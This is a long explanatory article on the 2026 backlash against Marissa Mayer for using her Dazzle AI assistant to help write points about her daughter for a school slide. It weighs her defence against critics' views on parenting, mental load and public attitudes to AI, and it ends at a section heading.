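# The backlash against Marissa Mayer for using AI to describe her daughter

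## What Mayer did and how the story spread

In late October 2026, Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, drew heavy criticism online over a slide for her daughter's school. The New York Times had reported that a teacher wanted three bullet points on what made the girl special, and that Mayer put the question to Dazzle, her startup's AI personal assistant. Dazzle learns about its user from the photos and screenshots on their phone. Many readers thought Mayer had used AI for something a parent should do herself. Mayer answered that she had been testing a prototype, and that it had reminded her of things she had forgotten.

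Mayer was Google's 20th employee, according to Fortune (2023), and stayed for 13 years. She led Google Search for more than a decade, according to her biography at Walmart, where she has been a board member since 2012. She ran Yahoo from July 2012 to June 2017. According to TMZ's *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Sparks Outrage After Asking AI For Answers* (2026), observers largely regard those years as a failure because she could not turn round a company already in decline. She took only two weeks of maternity leave while at Yahoo, so she often came up in arguments about mothers and ambition long before Dazzle existed. From 2018 she led Sunshine, a startup with an AI tool for managing contacts. Her next company, Dazzle AI, acquired it in 2025.

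### The slide

Mayer made the slide well before she told a reporter about it. Her daughter is one of identical twins, and the girls' fourth-grade teachers had emailed to ask for a slide celebrating each of them on their December birthday. Mayer pasted the email into Dazzle. She later told the Times that Dazzle "came back and was like, your daughter is empathetic, creative and an animal lover". *Marissa Mayer defends using her Dazzle AI to describe her daughter* (Constantin, 2026) has the fullest text of her own account, a post on X. In the post, she wrote that she combined what Dazzle found with a few points of her own and showed the slide to her husband, who asked how she had remembered such details. She then told him about the app.

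Neither Mayer nor the Times seems to have given a date for the email, but the evidence points to December 2025. The profile appeared in October 2026, so the December it refers to can be no later than 2025, and TMZ also places the episode in that year. Mayer wrote that her team had only just got an early prototype running, which fits the company's age. Dazzle AI announced its seed round, the first substantial money a startup raises from investors, on 23 December 2025. It raised $8 million at a $35 million valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Launches Agentic AI Startup*.

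Mayer was trying out an unfinished product inside her own company, about ten months before the public heard of it. That supports her description of the slide as a test. It does less to explain why the same slide was used in the interview as an example of what Dazzle can do for a busy mother.

### The profile and the reply

Alexandra Alter's profile ran in the Times's Style section on Sunday 25 October 2026, under the headline "She Knows Silicon Valley. Does She Know What Women Want From A.I.?" It opened with the slide and also described how Dazzle had helped Mayer plan a glow-in-the-dark pool party for her teenage son, down to the neon pool toys. Mayer said she was excited to get done in seconds what used to take minutes or hours. Alongside these details, the slide looked like another chore she had handed to AI.

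Mayer seems to have expected a friendly reception. *Marissa Mayer Hit for Asking AI to Name 3 Special Qualities* (Durante, 2026), published on the media news site Mediaite, reports that she promoted the profile twice on X that Sunday. She thanked the paper and recommended Dazzle, particularly to women, saying it understands taste and context. She does not mention the slide in the posts as Durante quoted them.

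By then the criticism had started. Keith Edwards called the anecdote "so bleak" on Sunday, and Yashar Ali also called it bleak on Monday. Kathryn Watson, a CBS News reporter, joked that she wouldn't have admitted such a thing under torture, and that Mayer had volunteered it to the Times. The commentator Molly Jong-Fast wrote that a parent is in a lot of trouble if an AI knows their ten-year-old better than they do. Some of the mockery had little to do with parenting. Jordan Zakarin, who was at Yahoo while Mayer was laying people off, suggested that a chatbot might have shown more empathy than she did.

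TMZ published the story before 7 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 26 October. Mayer posted her reply on X the same day, and Constantin had published it by late afternoon in New York. Mayer thanked the Times again and said she wanted to add context, chiefly that she had been testing the prototype. In the passages that Constantin and others quoted, she did not accuse Alter of getting anything wrong.

Mayer spoke to Fortune, which had hosted her at a conference earlier in the month, on the morning of Tuesday 27 October. The interview appeared that afternoon as Hinchliffe (2026), *Marissa Mayer's AI backlash reveals a bigger question*. Mayer told Hinchliffe that she had not made "a conscious decision to outsource" the task to AI. She added that Dazzle AI suggests uses to its customers but had never suggested this one.

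Some later reports have these dates wrong. *Former CEO faces backlash for admitting to using AI* (Desai, 2026), written for CTV News in Canada, dates the X post to Wednesday and the Fortune article to Thursday. The report came out that Wednesday, so the Thursday date cannot be right, and Constantin had already quoted the X post on Monday.

Desai's report is more useful on LinkedIn, where the argument differed from the one on X. Harpreet Kaur, who works at Microsoft, found the story appalling. She did not think Mayer was a bad parent, but she worried about where this kind of product is heading. Dylan Jones thought the whole thing was marketing. He wrote that Mayer can obviously name what is wonderful about her children, but Dazzle needed attention and an article in the Times would get it.

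Cole (2026) had made much the same argument the day before in *Marissa Mayer Can’t Keep Pretending 'Gender Doesn't Matter'*, published on the technology site 404 Media. Cole saw the anecdote as savvy media training, since no reporter could resist opening with it. That is possible, and the story certainly made Dazzle better known, but the only evidence for it is Mayer's experience with the press. Her conduct is at least as consistent with misjudging how the story would sound. She advertised the profile on Sunday for its account of taste and context, then spent Monday and Tuesday explaining the slide.

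### Where the accounts differ

Alter and Mayer disagree most sharply over the word "overwhelmed". Alter wrote that Mayer "felt overwhelmed by the range and complexity of potential answers", a sentence quoted in Georgia Garvey's column for The Alpena News, *Marissa Mayer’s AI is solving the wrong problems* (2026). Mayer wrote in her post, "I didn't use Dazzle because I was overwhelmed by making a slide." Alter was writing about the number of possible answers and Mayer about the work of making a slide, so the two sentences don't conflict, though Mayer's looks like a flat denial. Mayer comes close to agreeing with Alter in her next sentence, where she calls it "laughably limiting" to sum up a child in a few bullets, so in both accounts she has more to say about her daughter than the format allows.

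The accounts differ on why she opened the app. According to Alter, Mayer turned to Dazzle because the question was difficult. Mayer's post gives a similar reason, the narrowness of the format, but adds that she was curious about the prototype. In the Fortune interview a day later, the only explanation was that she was testing the app, and Hinchliffe reported that the test was whether Dazzle could tell the twins apart in photos. These reasons are compatible, but the emphasis shifted towards the test as the criticism went on.

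There is similar confusion over who used the phrase "impossible task". Durante attributed it to Mayer, but Loving (2026), in *Ex-Yahoo CEO Defends Using AI to Describe Her Daughter Amid Backlash*, quoted more of the sentence, which shows that the phrase is from Alter's narration of how the request felt. "Overwhelmed" also comes from the narration. Alter presumably based both on what Mayer told her, but neither is a direct quotation, so people can reasonably disagree about what Mayer meant.

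Other outlets then made the story simpler and worse. TMZ said Mayer drew "a complete blank", which is nearly the opposite of having too many answers, and turned the bullet points into three descriptive words. Cole wrote about things Mayer loves about her daughter, but the school had asked what made the girl special. One person on X said that anyone who can't think of three good things about their child shouldn't be a parent. That would be a fair reply to TMZ's version, but it doesn't address the version in the Times.

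Much of what Mayer added is compatible with the profile. Alter described one daughter and one teacher, while Mayer described two daughters, several teachers and a slide for each girl. In the profile, Dazzle produced three traits. Mayer wrote that it also found kindergarten projects she had forgotten and connected them to what her daughter is like now, which could have happened in the same session. The most important detail she added is that she put in points of her own. Several critics assumed that Dazzle had answered for her, but if her account is accurate, Dazzle supplied only part of the slide.

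Mayer's word is the only evidence for that, and for the pasted email, the forgotten projects, the app's success with the twins and her husband's astonishment. She was answering critics and defending a product she sells, and the details she added make both her and the product look better. Only the timing of the prototype has some outside support. But the original anecdote also rests on her word, because Alter got it from her. It would be odd to believe her about the three traits but dismiss everything else she said about the same slide. The email, Dazzle's full answer and the finished slide would settle most of this, but none of the reports described here reproduces them, and publishing them would expose more of a child's life to strangers.

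### How big the reaction was

Cole and Loving both wrote that the anecdote went viral, and Hinchliffe described Mayer as "a main character on social media" for two days, but none of them gave a figure. Durante's article reproduces many posts from X without view counts, and no one seems to have polled the public. Hinchliffe wrote that the complaints came from AI sceptics, rival AI companies and the mothers whom Dazzle AI hopes to win as customers.

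Within three days the story had spread from the Times's Style section to celebrity news, the technology and business press, Canadian television news and a British site, IBTimes UK. *'This Is So Bleak'* (2026), the IBTimes UK article, took its headline from the most repeated complaint. Garvey's column appeared in a Michigan newspaper on 3 November. The Week followed a week later with *Marissa Mayer* (2026), a digest of commentary from Fast Company, TechCrunch and Gizmodo.

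It is harder to say what share of readers disapproved. Reporters looking for a backlash pick harsh posts, though even their selections include milder ones, such as a post quoted by TMZ from someone who hoped the story was an exaggeration. There is also no sign of how the episode affected Dazzle's business. Mayer called the response from users "terrific" in her post of 26 October, but she gave no numbers, and it was too early for the criticism to have had much effect.

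The Week's digest of 10 November appears to be the last notable coverage. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a further statement from Mayer or any change to Dazzle in response to the criticism.

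## Mayer's defence: a product test that gave parents something back

Mayer gave her defence in parts over two days, mostly to people who had already made up their minds. It consists of several separate claims, some much stronger than others.

### Her reasons for using the app

Mayer argued most forcefully that the slide was a difficult test for the software. She wrote in her post, which Constantin reproduced, that she "fully expected it to struggle", because most facial recognition can't tell her identical twins apart. Dazzle had to find one girl in the family's photos, leave out her sister, and use the remaining photos to describe the first girl accurately. Asking a program something you already know helps you check whether it works, and few people can judge an answer about a child better than her mother. Seen this way, the question doesn't imply that Mayer had no answer of her own.

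The test was loose, though, because "empathetic, creative and an animal lover" could describe either twin, and Mayer hasn't said how Dazzle described the other one. The kindergarten projects are better evidence. One seems to have been a device for removing venom from snakes, and another was a playground for sand cats. If each was one girl's work, a guess would credit it to the right twin only half the time. But a name written on a drawing would have made the match much easier, and only someone with the photos could check for that.

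Mayer's second claim was about the format. With only three bullet points for ten years of a child's life, the hard part is choosing. Even Georgia Garvey, who called the episode "incredibly sad" in The Alpena News, granted that such a request can be tricky and feels like a task to a busy parent. Her advice was to stop worrying about the limit and write too much. But the limit alone is an odd reason to turn to Dazzle, because its three traits were as compressed as anything a parent would write. The projects suit the format better, because a class can learn more about a girl from one unusual, specific detail than from a general adjective.

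If Dazzle found things that Mayer had forgotten, she finished the slide with more to say about her daughter than when she started, which changes the story more than any other part of her account. She wrote that she and her husband "marveled" at what AI could unlock from their camera rolls, according to Desai. A critical TechCrunch article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are AI Execs Too Out of Touch* (2026), described the daughter's projects as illustrations of her creativity and care for animals, and conceded the point with "Fair enough" before turning to the other family jobs that Mayer gives to the app. A parent could reasonably want such photos found, though whether they help a parent remember is a question for psychology.

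Mayer also had the final say over the slide, adding her own points before she showed it to anyone. She told Hinchliffe that she hadn't taken the backlash as a comment on her parenting, because she "was going to do a slide anyway".

Her last two claims were about Dazzle in general. She said that the company doesn't suggest using the app to make slides like hers, and that nearly everyone uses it differently. She also said she didn't want to come between parents and their children, and that "what I'm trying to do is give them time." Of her claims, the one about time fits the slide worst, because by her own account making it hadn't overwhelmed her, so there was little time to save. It is an argument for Dazzle's other uses, and it depends on how much planning mothers do.

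### Who carries the mental load

Mental load, which sociologists often call cognitive labour, is the work of anticipating, planning and keeping track of what a household needs. It includes noticing that a child has outgrown her shoes, but not driving to the shop for new ones.

*The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (Daminger, 2019) drew on 70 interviews with members of 35 couples. Daminger divided cognitive labor into four parts: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding among them, and monitoring whether the decision worked. Women did more of this work overall, especially the anticipating and monitoring, while men and women took part in decisions about equally. A father might have an equal say in which summer camp to choose, although only the mother had noticed that places were running out. Partners often fail to see this work because so much of it happens in one person's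 head, and Daminger found that it was a frequent source of conflict. Her sample was small and mostly well off, so the study is better evidence of how couples divide the work than of how large the gap is nationally.

*A Typology of US Parents' Mental Loads* (Weeks and Ruppanner, 2024) surveyed 3,000 American parents. Mothers reported handling 71% of mental load tasks, and fathers reported handling 45%. The gap was widest for frequent tasks, such as organising childcare and cleaning, where mothers reported handling 79% and fathers 37%. For occasional tasks, such as finances and home repairs, fathers reported handling more than mothers did, 65% against 53%.

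The two overall figures add up to 116%, so some parents must be overstating what they do or counting shared tasks as their own. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but the direction is clear because fathers put their own share below half.

Aviv and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive household labor*, asked 322 mothers of young children how they and their partners divided a list of household tasks. The mothers said they did about 73% of the thinking and planning and 64% of the physical work. Those with a larger share of the cognitive work also reported more depression, stress and burnout. Only mothers answered, and the survey can't show whether the load caused the distress or whether distressed mothers judged their share to be larger. Still, all three studies have consistent findings, and Mayer is right that there is a real burden to relieve.

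### An assistant built for mothers

Ten days before the Times profile ran, Mayer explained at a Fortune conference how Dazzle was meant to help. Gerut (2026), who covered the event for Fortune, reports that the idea came from Sunshine, where Mayer's team judged about 60% of the photos on a typical phone to be worth sharing. She described the rest as "all the stuff we need to get done", such as a dentist's appointment card or a picture of a child's cleats as a reminder to buy a bigger pair. Dazzle is supposed to read these photos and pass the jobs to human and AI agents, making it a to-do list "that gets itself done".

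This matches Daminger's findings well. An ordinary to-do list still relies on someone to notice each task and type it in. A photo of the cleats records a need that a parent has spotted but may well forget. An app that picks up that need and follows through would take on some of the monitoring, one of the parts that fall most heavily on women. Mayer told the Times that women "tend to take more photos", a remark repeated in The Week. If so, the app would have more photos to use on a mother's phone than on a father's.

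AJ Dellinger of Gizmodo, quoted in The Week's digest, thought it was nice to see Mayer build a product for women. Dellinger argued that most tech leaders have been men, and that their biases have shaped everything from training data to how AI models communicate. A founder who has had to keep track of children's shoe sizes may well see a use for software that others have missed.

Dazzle can answer only part of that complaint. Pageau (2026), in *Marissa Meyer launches Dazzle AI photo app*, quotes Mayer as saying that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, have reached "consistent excellence". This suggests Dazzle runs on other companies' models. If it does, Mayer can choose what the app is for and how it behaves, but she inherits any biases in the training data. The company's mission, as Pageau gives it, is to make technology more intuitive and useful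 in everyday life, with no mention of women or mothers.

It also isn't clear that women still lack AI they want to use. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis et al., 2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found that women used these tools less than men almost everywhere. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) estimated that the share of users with typically feminine first names rose from 37% in January 2024 to about 52% by the middle of 2025. First names are a rough guide to gender, and ChatGPT is only one product, but a general assistant seems to have closed the gap without being aimed at women. Mayer told the Fortune audience that Dazzle's early adopters were mostly men and that she hoped women would follow.

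A more serious problem is that an assistant on a mother's phone could reduce her workload but still leave her responsible for it. She would still have to set it up, check its suggestions and notice its mistakes, which is itself a kind of monitoring. Mayer has proposed that her assistant could coordinate plans with her husband's, according to the TechCrunch excerpt on Slashdot. That might spread the work more evenly, or both people might get reminders while only one acts on them. Mayer doesn't seem to have published any figures on how much time Dazzle saves, or for whom.

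### From planning a party to praising a child

Even if Dazzle does everything Mayer hopes, that doesn't mean it should help with a birthday tribute. Of Daminger's four parts, the teachers had already done the anticipating when they wrote to ask for a slide. Someone still had to remember the deadline, find a picture and send the file, and research on mental load gives a good reason to let software help with those tasks. But Mayer asked Dazzle for the content. In Daminger's terms, it identified some options and she decided among them.

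So the request does fall within the definition of cognitive labour, but studies of mental load don't show that mothers would be glad to lose every part of it. They measure who does the work, and sometimes how it relates to stress. The case for relief is strongest where the work is constant and nobody else notices it, whereas a birthday slide comes up only occasionally and is meant for other people to see.

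A defender could reply that time saved on shoes and dentists leaves more time for the slide. That's a good argument for Dazzle, but it also suggests that parents should spend that time on the slide. A better justification is that the forgotten projects made the slide richer, which doesn't depend on mental load and would apply equally to a parent with a free afternoon. The help was worth having if it gave the daughter a fuller and more accurate tribute, but not if it only produced three adjectives that her mother could have written unaided, even if mothers are overworked.

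Mayer didn't separate these two arguments in the Times interview. She talked about handing over the mental load of "figuring out the theme for your child's birthday party", and said she had used Dazzle to plan a playdate, book holiday activities and choose a Halloween costume. Some of these are logistics, while others are things many families enjoy working out together. When Alter asked whether a frictionless future planned by AI was depressing, Mayer replied, "I haven't really thought that through." The answer was candid, but it fits poorly with her assurance two days after publication that she wasn't trying to get between parents and children, because keeping the app out of that relationship would require some idea of which tasks are part of it.

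### A test and a sales pitch

Mayer could have been testing Dazzle, as she said, and still have offered the story to a reporter as a point in its favour. For that reason, some readers took "I was testing it" as an excuse invented after the fact, but founders routinely try prototypes in their own lives, and a test that goes surprisingly well makes a natural anecdote. Even TMZ, in an unfriendly article, wrote that she brought up the slide to explain how the app worked.

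Dazzle had formally launched on 29 September, though, and by October Mayer had had months to find other examples, such as the cleats, which she used on stage that month. Her point that the slide was never a suggested use is also weaker than it sounds, because a founder's example in a national newspaper will reach far more people than a list of suggestions inside an invite-only app, and readers could reasonably take it as a recommendation.

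Dylan Jones, on LinkedIn, and Cole, in a different form, suggested that the anecdote was marketing. In one sense it obviously was, since Mayer was giving an interview about a new product and told a story that she thought made it look good. The more interesting version of the suggestion is that she told the story because she expected it to annoy people.

A message to a publicist predicting the reaction would be good evidence that Mayer provoked the backlash deliberately, as would a campaign prepared in advance to turn it into sign-ups. It would also help to know whether she had told the anecdote to other audiences and seen them react badly. No such evidence has come out. A rise in downloads afterwards would prove little, because an accidental controversy can also bring in users.

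The known facts about the business point mildly the other way. Dazzle was still invite-only in mid-October, according to Gerut, so a burst of attention could fill a waiting list but couldn't quickly bring in many users. Mayer plans to charge subscription fees, transaction fees or both, and a company that takes a cut of purchases would gain more from a story about pool toys than from one about a school slide. The people most likely to take offence were mothers, whom she was still trying to win over.

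Leah Greenberg, a progressive activist quoted in the TechCrunch article, thought instead that Mayer's willingness to tell a reporter showed how far Silicon Valley's culture had diverged from everyone else's. That is a lot to conclude from one anecdote, but the only earlier viewer of the slide Mayer has described, her husband, was impressed.

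## The critics' case: praising a child is not a chore

Mayer's account answers the charge that she couldn't describe her own daughter, but many of her critics had other complaints that would stand even if her account were entirely true. Some thought that praising a child is worth doing for its own sake. Others were uneasy about where products like Dazzle are heading, or saw Mayer as one more technology executive who had misread the public. People on social media tended to group these complaints under the word "bleak", but they rest on different evidence, so a reader could accept one without the others.

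### A task to relish

Georgia Garvey, in a column in The Alpena News, made the fullest case that Mayer should have wanted to do the slide herself. Garvey wrote that talking about how wonderful her children are is one of her main joys, and that she has to stop herself once she starts. She assumed that the teacher meant to show the slide to the class, or at least to the girl. She therefore saw it as a chance for Mayer to tell her daughter what she loves about her, and called it "a task to relish".

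Her argument relies on a difference between jobs people do only for the result and jobs worth doing partly for the time spent on them. If new cleats arrive in the right size, it doesn't matter who ordered them. But to write a tribute, a parent has to think about one child for a while, and much of the good comes from that. The speed that excited Mayer is therefore a poor reason to use an app for a tribute, even if it's a fine reason to use one for ordering cleats.

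Garvey also thought Mayer had nothing to fear from getting the slide wrong. She asked what would have happened if Mayer had gone on too long, or had left something out because another detail stuck in her mind. Nobody was going to grade the slide, and Garvey wrote, "What test did Mayer think was worth cheating on?" A parent's odd choices may be worth more to a child than a balanced summary, since they show which moments the parent remembers most.

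Her most serious charge is that using AI in this way teaches both the child and the parent that appearing to know the child mattered more than knowing her. This charge is reasonable because a girl who reads "creative" on her mother's slide learns that her mother thinks she is creative, and also that her mother has been paying attention. If software generated the word, the description may still be right, but the girl has been misled about her mother's attention.

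That criticism fits the story in the profile better than the one Mayer told afterwards, in which she added points of her own and recognised the old projects. By her account, she probably spent longer thinking about her daughter than a parent who types three adjectives and sends the file. Nobody has reported what the girl thinks, and reporters were right not to ask her.

Parents have also long used other people's words. They buy birthday cards with verses by strangers, read out poems at weddings and ask a grandparent what to put in a speech. Few people would take a printed verse as proof that a mother doesn't know her child, because she chose the card and signed it. By this standard, picking "animal lover" from a list of suggestions about one girl is at least as personal as picking a card.

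The comparison with cards helps Mayer only up to a point, because anyone can see that a card is printed. The child gives her mother credit for choosing it and for whatever she wrote inside. A slide about what makes a girl special looks like her parents' own work, and even Mayer's husband thought the details were Mayer's own memories until she explained. But a mother who got one of her bullet points from a grandmother wouldn't normally say so, and hardly anyone would feel deceived. People accept unacknowledged help from someone who knows and loves the child. Psychologists have begun to test whether people extend that acceptance to software, using experiments on AI-written messages.

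Garvey's argument is also weak because it starts from her own pleasure in the task. Hinchliffe described the dispute over the slide as one about what counts as "grunt work", and parents will disagree about that. Some love baking the cake and dread the speech. A father who writes slowly in the school's language, or who finds praise embarrassing, might serve his daughter better with some help. Garvey gives parents a reason to want to write the slide, but not a reason to condemn those who find it hard. Her criticism applies more strongly to Mayer than to such a father, because Mayer says she wasn't struggling.

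Garvey extended the argument to the pool party, saying that no teenager needs an elaborate theme. In her view, the work Mayer wants to offload either makes life worth living or doesn't need doing at all. This is a fair criticism of the examples in the profile, but it leaves out unpleasant tasks that still have to be done, such as booking a dentist's appointment.

### Where the products are heading

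Harpreet Kaur, the Microsoft employee whose LinkedIn post Desai quoted, wrote that Mayer was "revealing where this category is headed", and that as a parent she wasn't sure she wanted to go there with AI. Although one slide for a fourth-grade class does no identifiable harm, Kaur worries about what happens when companies sell this kind of help to millions of families.

Her worry is reasonable partly because there is no technical difference between the errands and the tributes. The same search through the same photos can find a picture of outgrown cleats or a forgotten kindergarten project. Mayer's assurance that Dazzle AI had never suggested such a use is also concerning, because it means she thought of it herself.

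The habit could also spread between families. If several parents in a class hand in slides full of details from old photos, a parent who writes from memory may start to look careless, which makes using an app less of a free choice. Desai reports that Mayer defended her use of Dazzle as "an individual experience". That is a good answer to people who called her a bad mother, but not to Kaur, who was asking what would happen if many parents did the same.

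Kral (2026) raises a commercial version of the same worry. In *DaddyGPT?*, published on the left-wing news site Truthout a month after the profile, Kral argues that technology companies are pushing AI on overworked and underpaid parents to increase revenue. Those parents have the least time to decide which parenting tasks they would rather do themselves. Companies that charge a subscription for an assistant or take a cut of purchases made through it also gain little from having it tell parents to put the phone down.

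Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the best-documented example of the drift that Kaur fears. His early remarks were modest. *奥特曼的ChatGPT育儿大法，捅了马蜂窝* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), traces them to OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, where Altman said he was constantly asking ChatGPT about his baby son's development. He knew that parents had managed without AI for countless generations, but he was asking it questions he would otherwise have taken to a paediatrician at two in the morning.

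That December, Altman said on *The Tonight Show* that he couldn't imagine "figuring out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT". *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) was still discussing the line six months later. As an example, Altman said he had worried that his son wasn't crawling at six months, and had calmed down after reading ChatGPT's answer that babies develop at different rates. He immediately added that people can do without ChatGPT. Critics usually leave out the example and the caveat, which show that he was describing something close to looking up a worry in a baby book.

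Around the beginning of August 2026, Altman went much further, suggesting on X that parents connect the family calendar to ChatGPT, tell it their children's interests, and have it make a podcast for the drive to school. It might cover one child's football match that afternoon, the other's coming birthday and some news. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼提出用AI打造亲子晨间播客，遭网友批评* (2026), another Chinese report, he called this a "cool use case" and said he had heard of it from someone else.

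Alex Hirsch, who created the Disney cartoon *Gravity Falls*, replied to Altman by asking why he didn't just talk to his kids. 量子位 reported that by 8 August the reply had about 202,000 likes and Altman's post about 11,000. In the outlet's view, people objected to an AI deciding what a parent and child would talk about in the car, not to it keeping the family calendar.

In a little over a year, Altman's examples went from medical reassurance to the conversation itself. They are one executive's examples and don't show what parents actually do. Survey evidence on this is thin. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey, found that one in ten US adults had used a chatbot for emotional support, while search and work were the most common uses. That figure covers all adults and doesn't measure how parents use chatbots in raising children.

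The best answer to Kaur is that people can use AI for some parts of parenting without handing over the rest. A father who asks about crawling at two in the morning is not starting to automate the school run. *Can AI improve my parenting?* (Shrimsley, 2026), a Financial Times columnist's response to Altman, accepts that AI can be useful in raising children but rejects the uses Altman proposed. Hally Peck, a working mother of two, told Business Insider that she uses an assistant for school arrangements, activities and birthday reminders because time is her family's scarcest resource. These uses save her time on planning, and a birthday reminder still leaves the celebrating to her.

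Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, conceded much of the critics' point that same weekend. IT之家 reported that he wrote that colleagues disliked getting requests from ChatGPT that they would happily have carried out for a co-worker. He concluded that people want AI to save them time or improve their time together, not to be a barrier between them. Companies that believe this have a business reason to keep AI from coming between people. Ridicule on the scale that Altman and Mayer received gives them another reason, so Kaur's forecast may turn out wrong partly because people like her spoke up.

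### Whether technology leaders misread people

Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch saw the slide as typical of Silicon Valley. In a passage excerpted by The Week, she wrote that Mayer is hardly the first "sheltered billionaire" to suggest outsourcing child rearing to a computer that can't understand human emotion. She mentioned Altman's newborn and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's hopes that people will turn to AI for emotional support or romance. Silberling thought the attitude came partly from an industry that prizes efficiency in everything. She argued that this is fine for semiconductors and electric vehicles, but that "our relationships with other people are not a tech product."

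Executives needn't be cold to think this way. People who have spent decades making things faster tend to ask how long a job takes and how to shorten it, and they may ask the same about a birthday slide without noticing the difference. That would explain why Mayer told the story so cheerfully and then recommended the profile to her followers. Garvey made a similar complaint about money, contrasting themed parties with the world most parents live in, where groceries cost more every day.

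In 2024 Google withdrew an advertisement in which a father uses AI to write a fan letter for his daughter. María José Gutiérrez Chávez of Fast Company, also excerpted in The Week, cited it as a reason Mayer should have known about the growing unease over machines that replace thinking. The fan letter was the daughter's to write, so using AI took away a chance to say something in her own words, whereas the slide was always a parent's job. But both companies showed off their products with writing that people value because a particular person wrote it.

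The more recent row, over Altman's podcast idea, came less than three months before the profile. InternetUA's *Замість розмови з дітьми — ШІ-подкаст* (2026), a Ukrainian report on it, quotes the comedian Gianmarco Soresi, who was astonished that the man trying to sell America on AI had thought the idea would appeal to anyone. People were still discussing Altman's parenting in October. On the 12th, thirteen days before Mayer's profile appeared, Mullally's (2026) Irish Times column, *No, you don't need AI to read your child a bedtime story*, mocked his self-satisfaction about using a language model to raise his child.

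*Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) offers a reason why such warnings don't get through. Wilkins argues that executives treat public anger as a lack of trust that better messaging can fix, when people are angry about what AI is doing to their lives. The main example is a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg, who promised that AI will "free up time for the things you enjoy". Mayer said almost the same about parents when she defended Dazzle. The promise is attractive in general, but it sounded strange next to Mayer's example, which Garvey and many others would have listed among the things they enjoy.

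Silberling's evidence is a handful of embarrassments, though. Journalists write about those and not about AI advertisements that nobody minded, so her examples can't show how often executives misjudge people. Brockman's post seems to be a case where an executive judged them correctly. Silberling's remark about emotion also matters less here than it would for an AI companion, because software can find a photo of a school project without understanding love. And the industry keeps attracting customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its leaders don't know what people want.

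### What polls can add

Polls are a better guide to public feeling than likes on X, if one checks what the pollsters asked. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, carried out on 24–28 September 2026, a month before the profile. Its margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Asked whether AI's development was too fast, about right or too slow, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

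This is weak evidence of how people feel about using AI for birthday slides. The question was about how fast AI is moving in the country as a whole, and about eight in ten of the same people said the government should make it a high priority to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. Someone who fears for their job could answer "too fast" and still be happy to let an app describe their daughter.

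Pew Research Center asks a question closer to the case: how the increased use of AI "in daily life" makes people feel. In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. In 2021, the figures were 37%, 45% and 18%. Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the concerned share jumped from 38% to 52%, and it has hardly moved since. Americans had therefore been wary for three years when Mayer spoke to the Times, so a sudden change of mood doesn't explain the backlash.

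The 9% is easy to misread, because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys for Our World in Data. The wording changed the size of each group a good deal, and only 9% gave the positive answer in Gallup's survey too. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the negative balance doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

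Americans have nonetheless kept using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) tracks how often people use it "for personal activities in your everyday life". Daily users rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, and those who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. The November survey had 1,090 respondents. On these figures, Mayer was right that many people want AI in their private lives. They may not want it for everything, though, and the survey question doesn't distinguish between using AI for a recipe and using it for a eulogy.

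People also judge AI more harshly when they consider its effect on society rather than on themselves. In a February Pew Research Center survey, 40% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. For the effect on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive. Kaur drew a roughly similar distinction between one mother and a whole category of products, but the survey respondents were thinking of AI in general and may have had jobs or false information in mind.

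These figures should not be generalized to people everywhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The exceptions may be related to wealth and familiarity with AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the same research found people in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

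The American polls give Silberling's argument limited support. They suggest that an executive who tells a US newspaper about AI in her family life should expect a wary audience, which Mayer apparently didn't. But the questions are about AI and don't mention parents, children or personal writing, and the samples are of all adults, not the mothers whom Dazzle wants as customers. We can't tell from the polls whether the people who disliked the story objected to the slide, to Mayer or to AI as such.

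A survey experiment could separate some of these objections. A pollster could describe the slide to random groups of parents and vary only whether the mother got the three traits from an AI assistant, the girl's grandmother, or an hour with an old photo album. If parents disapproved of the grandmother's help as much as the assistant's, Garvey would be right that people think a mother should do this herself. If they disapproved only of the assistant's help, they would be objecting to the use of AI. Another group could read that the assistant found the old photos but the mother wrote every word, which is closer to the part of the story Mayer most wanted people to hear.

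## The middle view: AI for logistics and nothing more

Some people want AI to take over family administration, such as booking the dentist, but not to praise their children. They would leave affection to parents, who should then have more time for it. Hinchliffe spoke to two people in the family technology business who hold this view. Nathalie Mansueti Stratton co-founded Hearth, which makes a smart whiteboard and calendar for the home. She said the mothers who buy it want AI to "handle logistics—and nothing more", from meal plans to school forms, so they can put their energy into "making magic with their kids". Leslie Feinzaig, an early-stage investor, said the real opportunity was technology that does the grunt work and gives parents time to work, rest and be with their children.

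Mayer could agree with nearly all of this, since she also says she wants to give parents time. But Stratton would limit AI to logistics, and the birthday slide seems to go beyond that.

### Who is making the case

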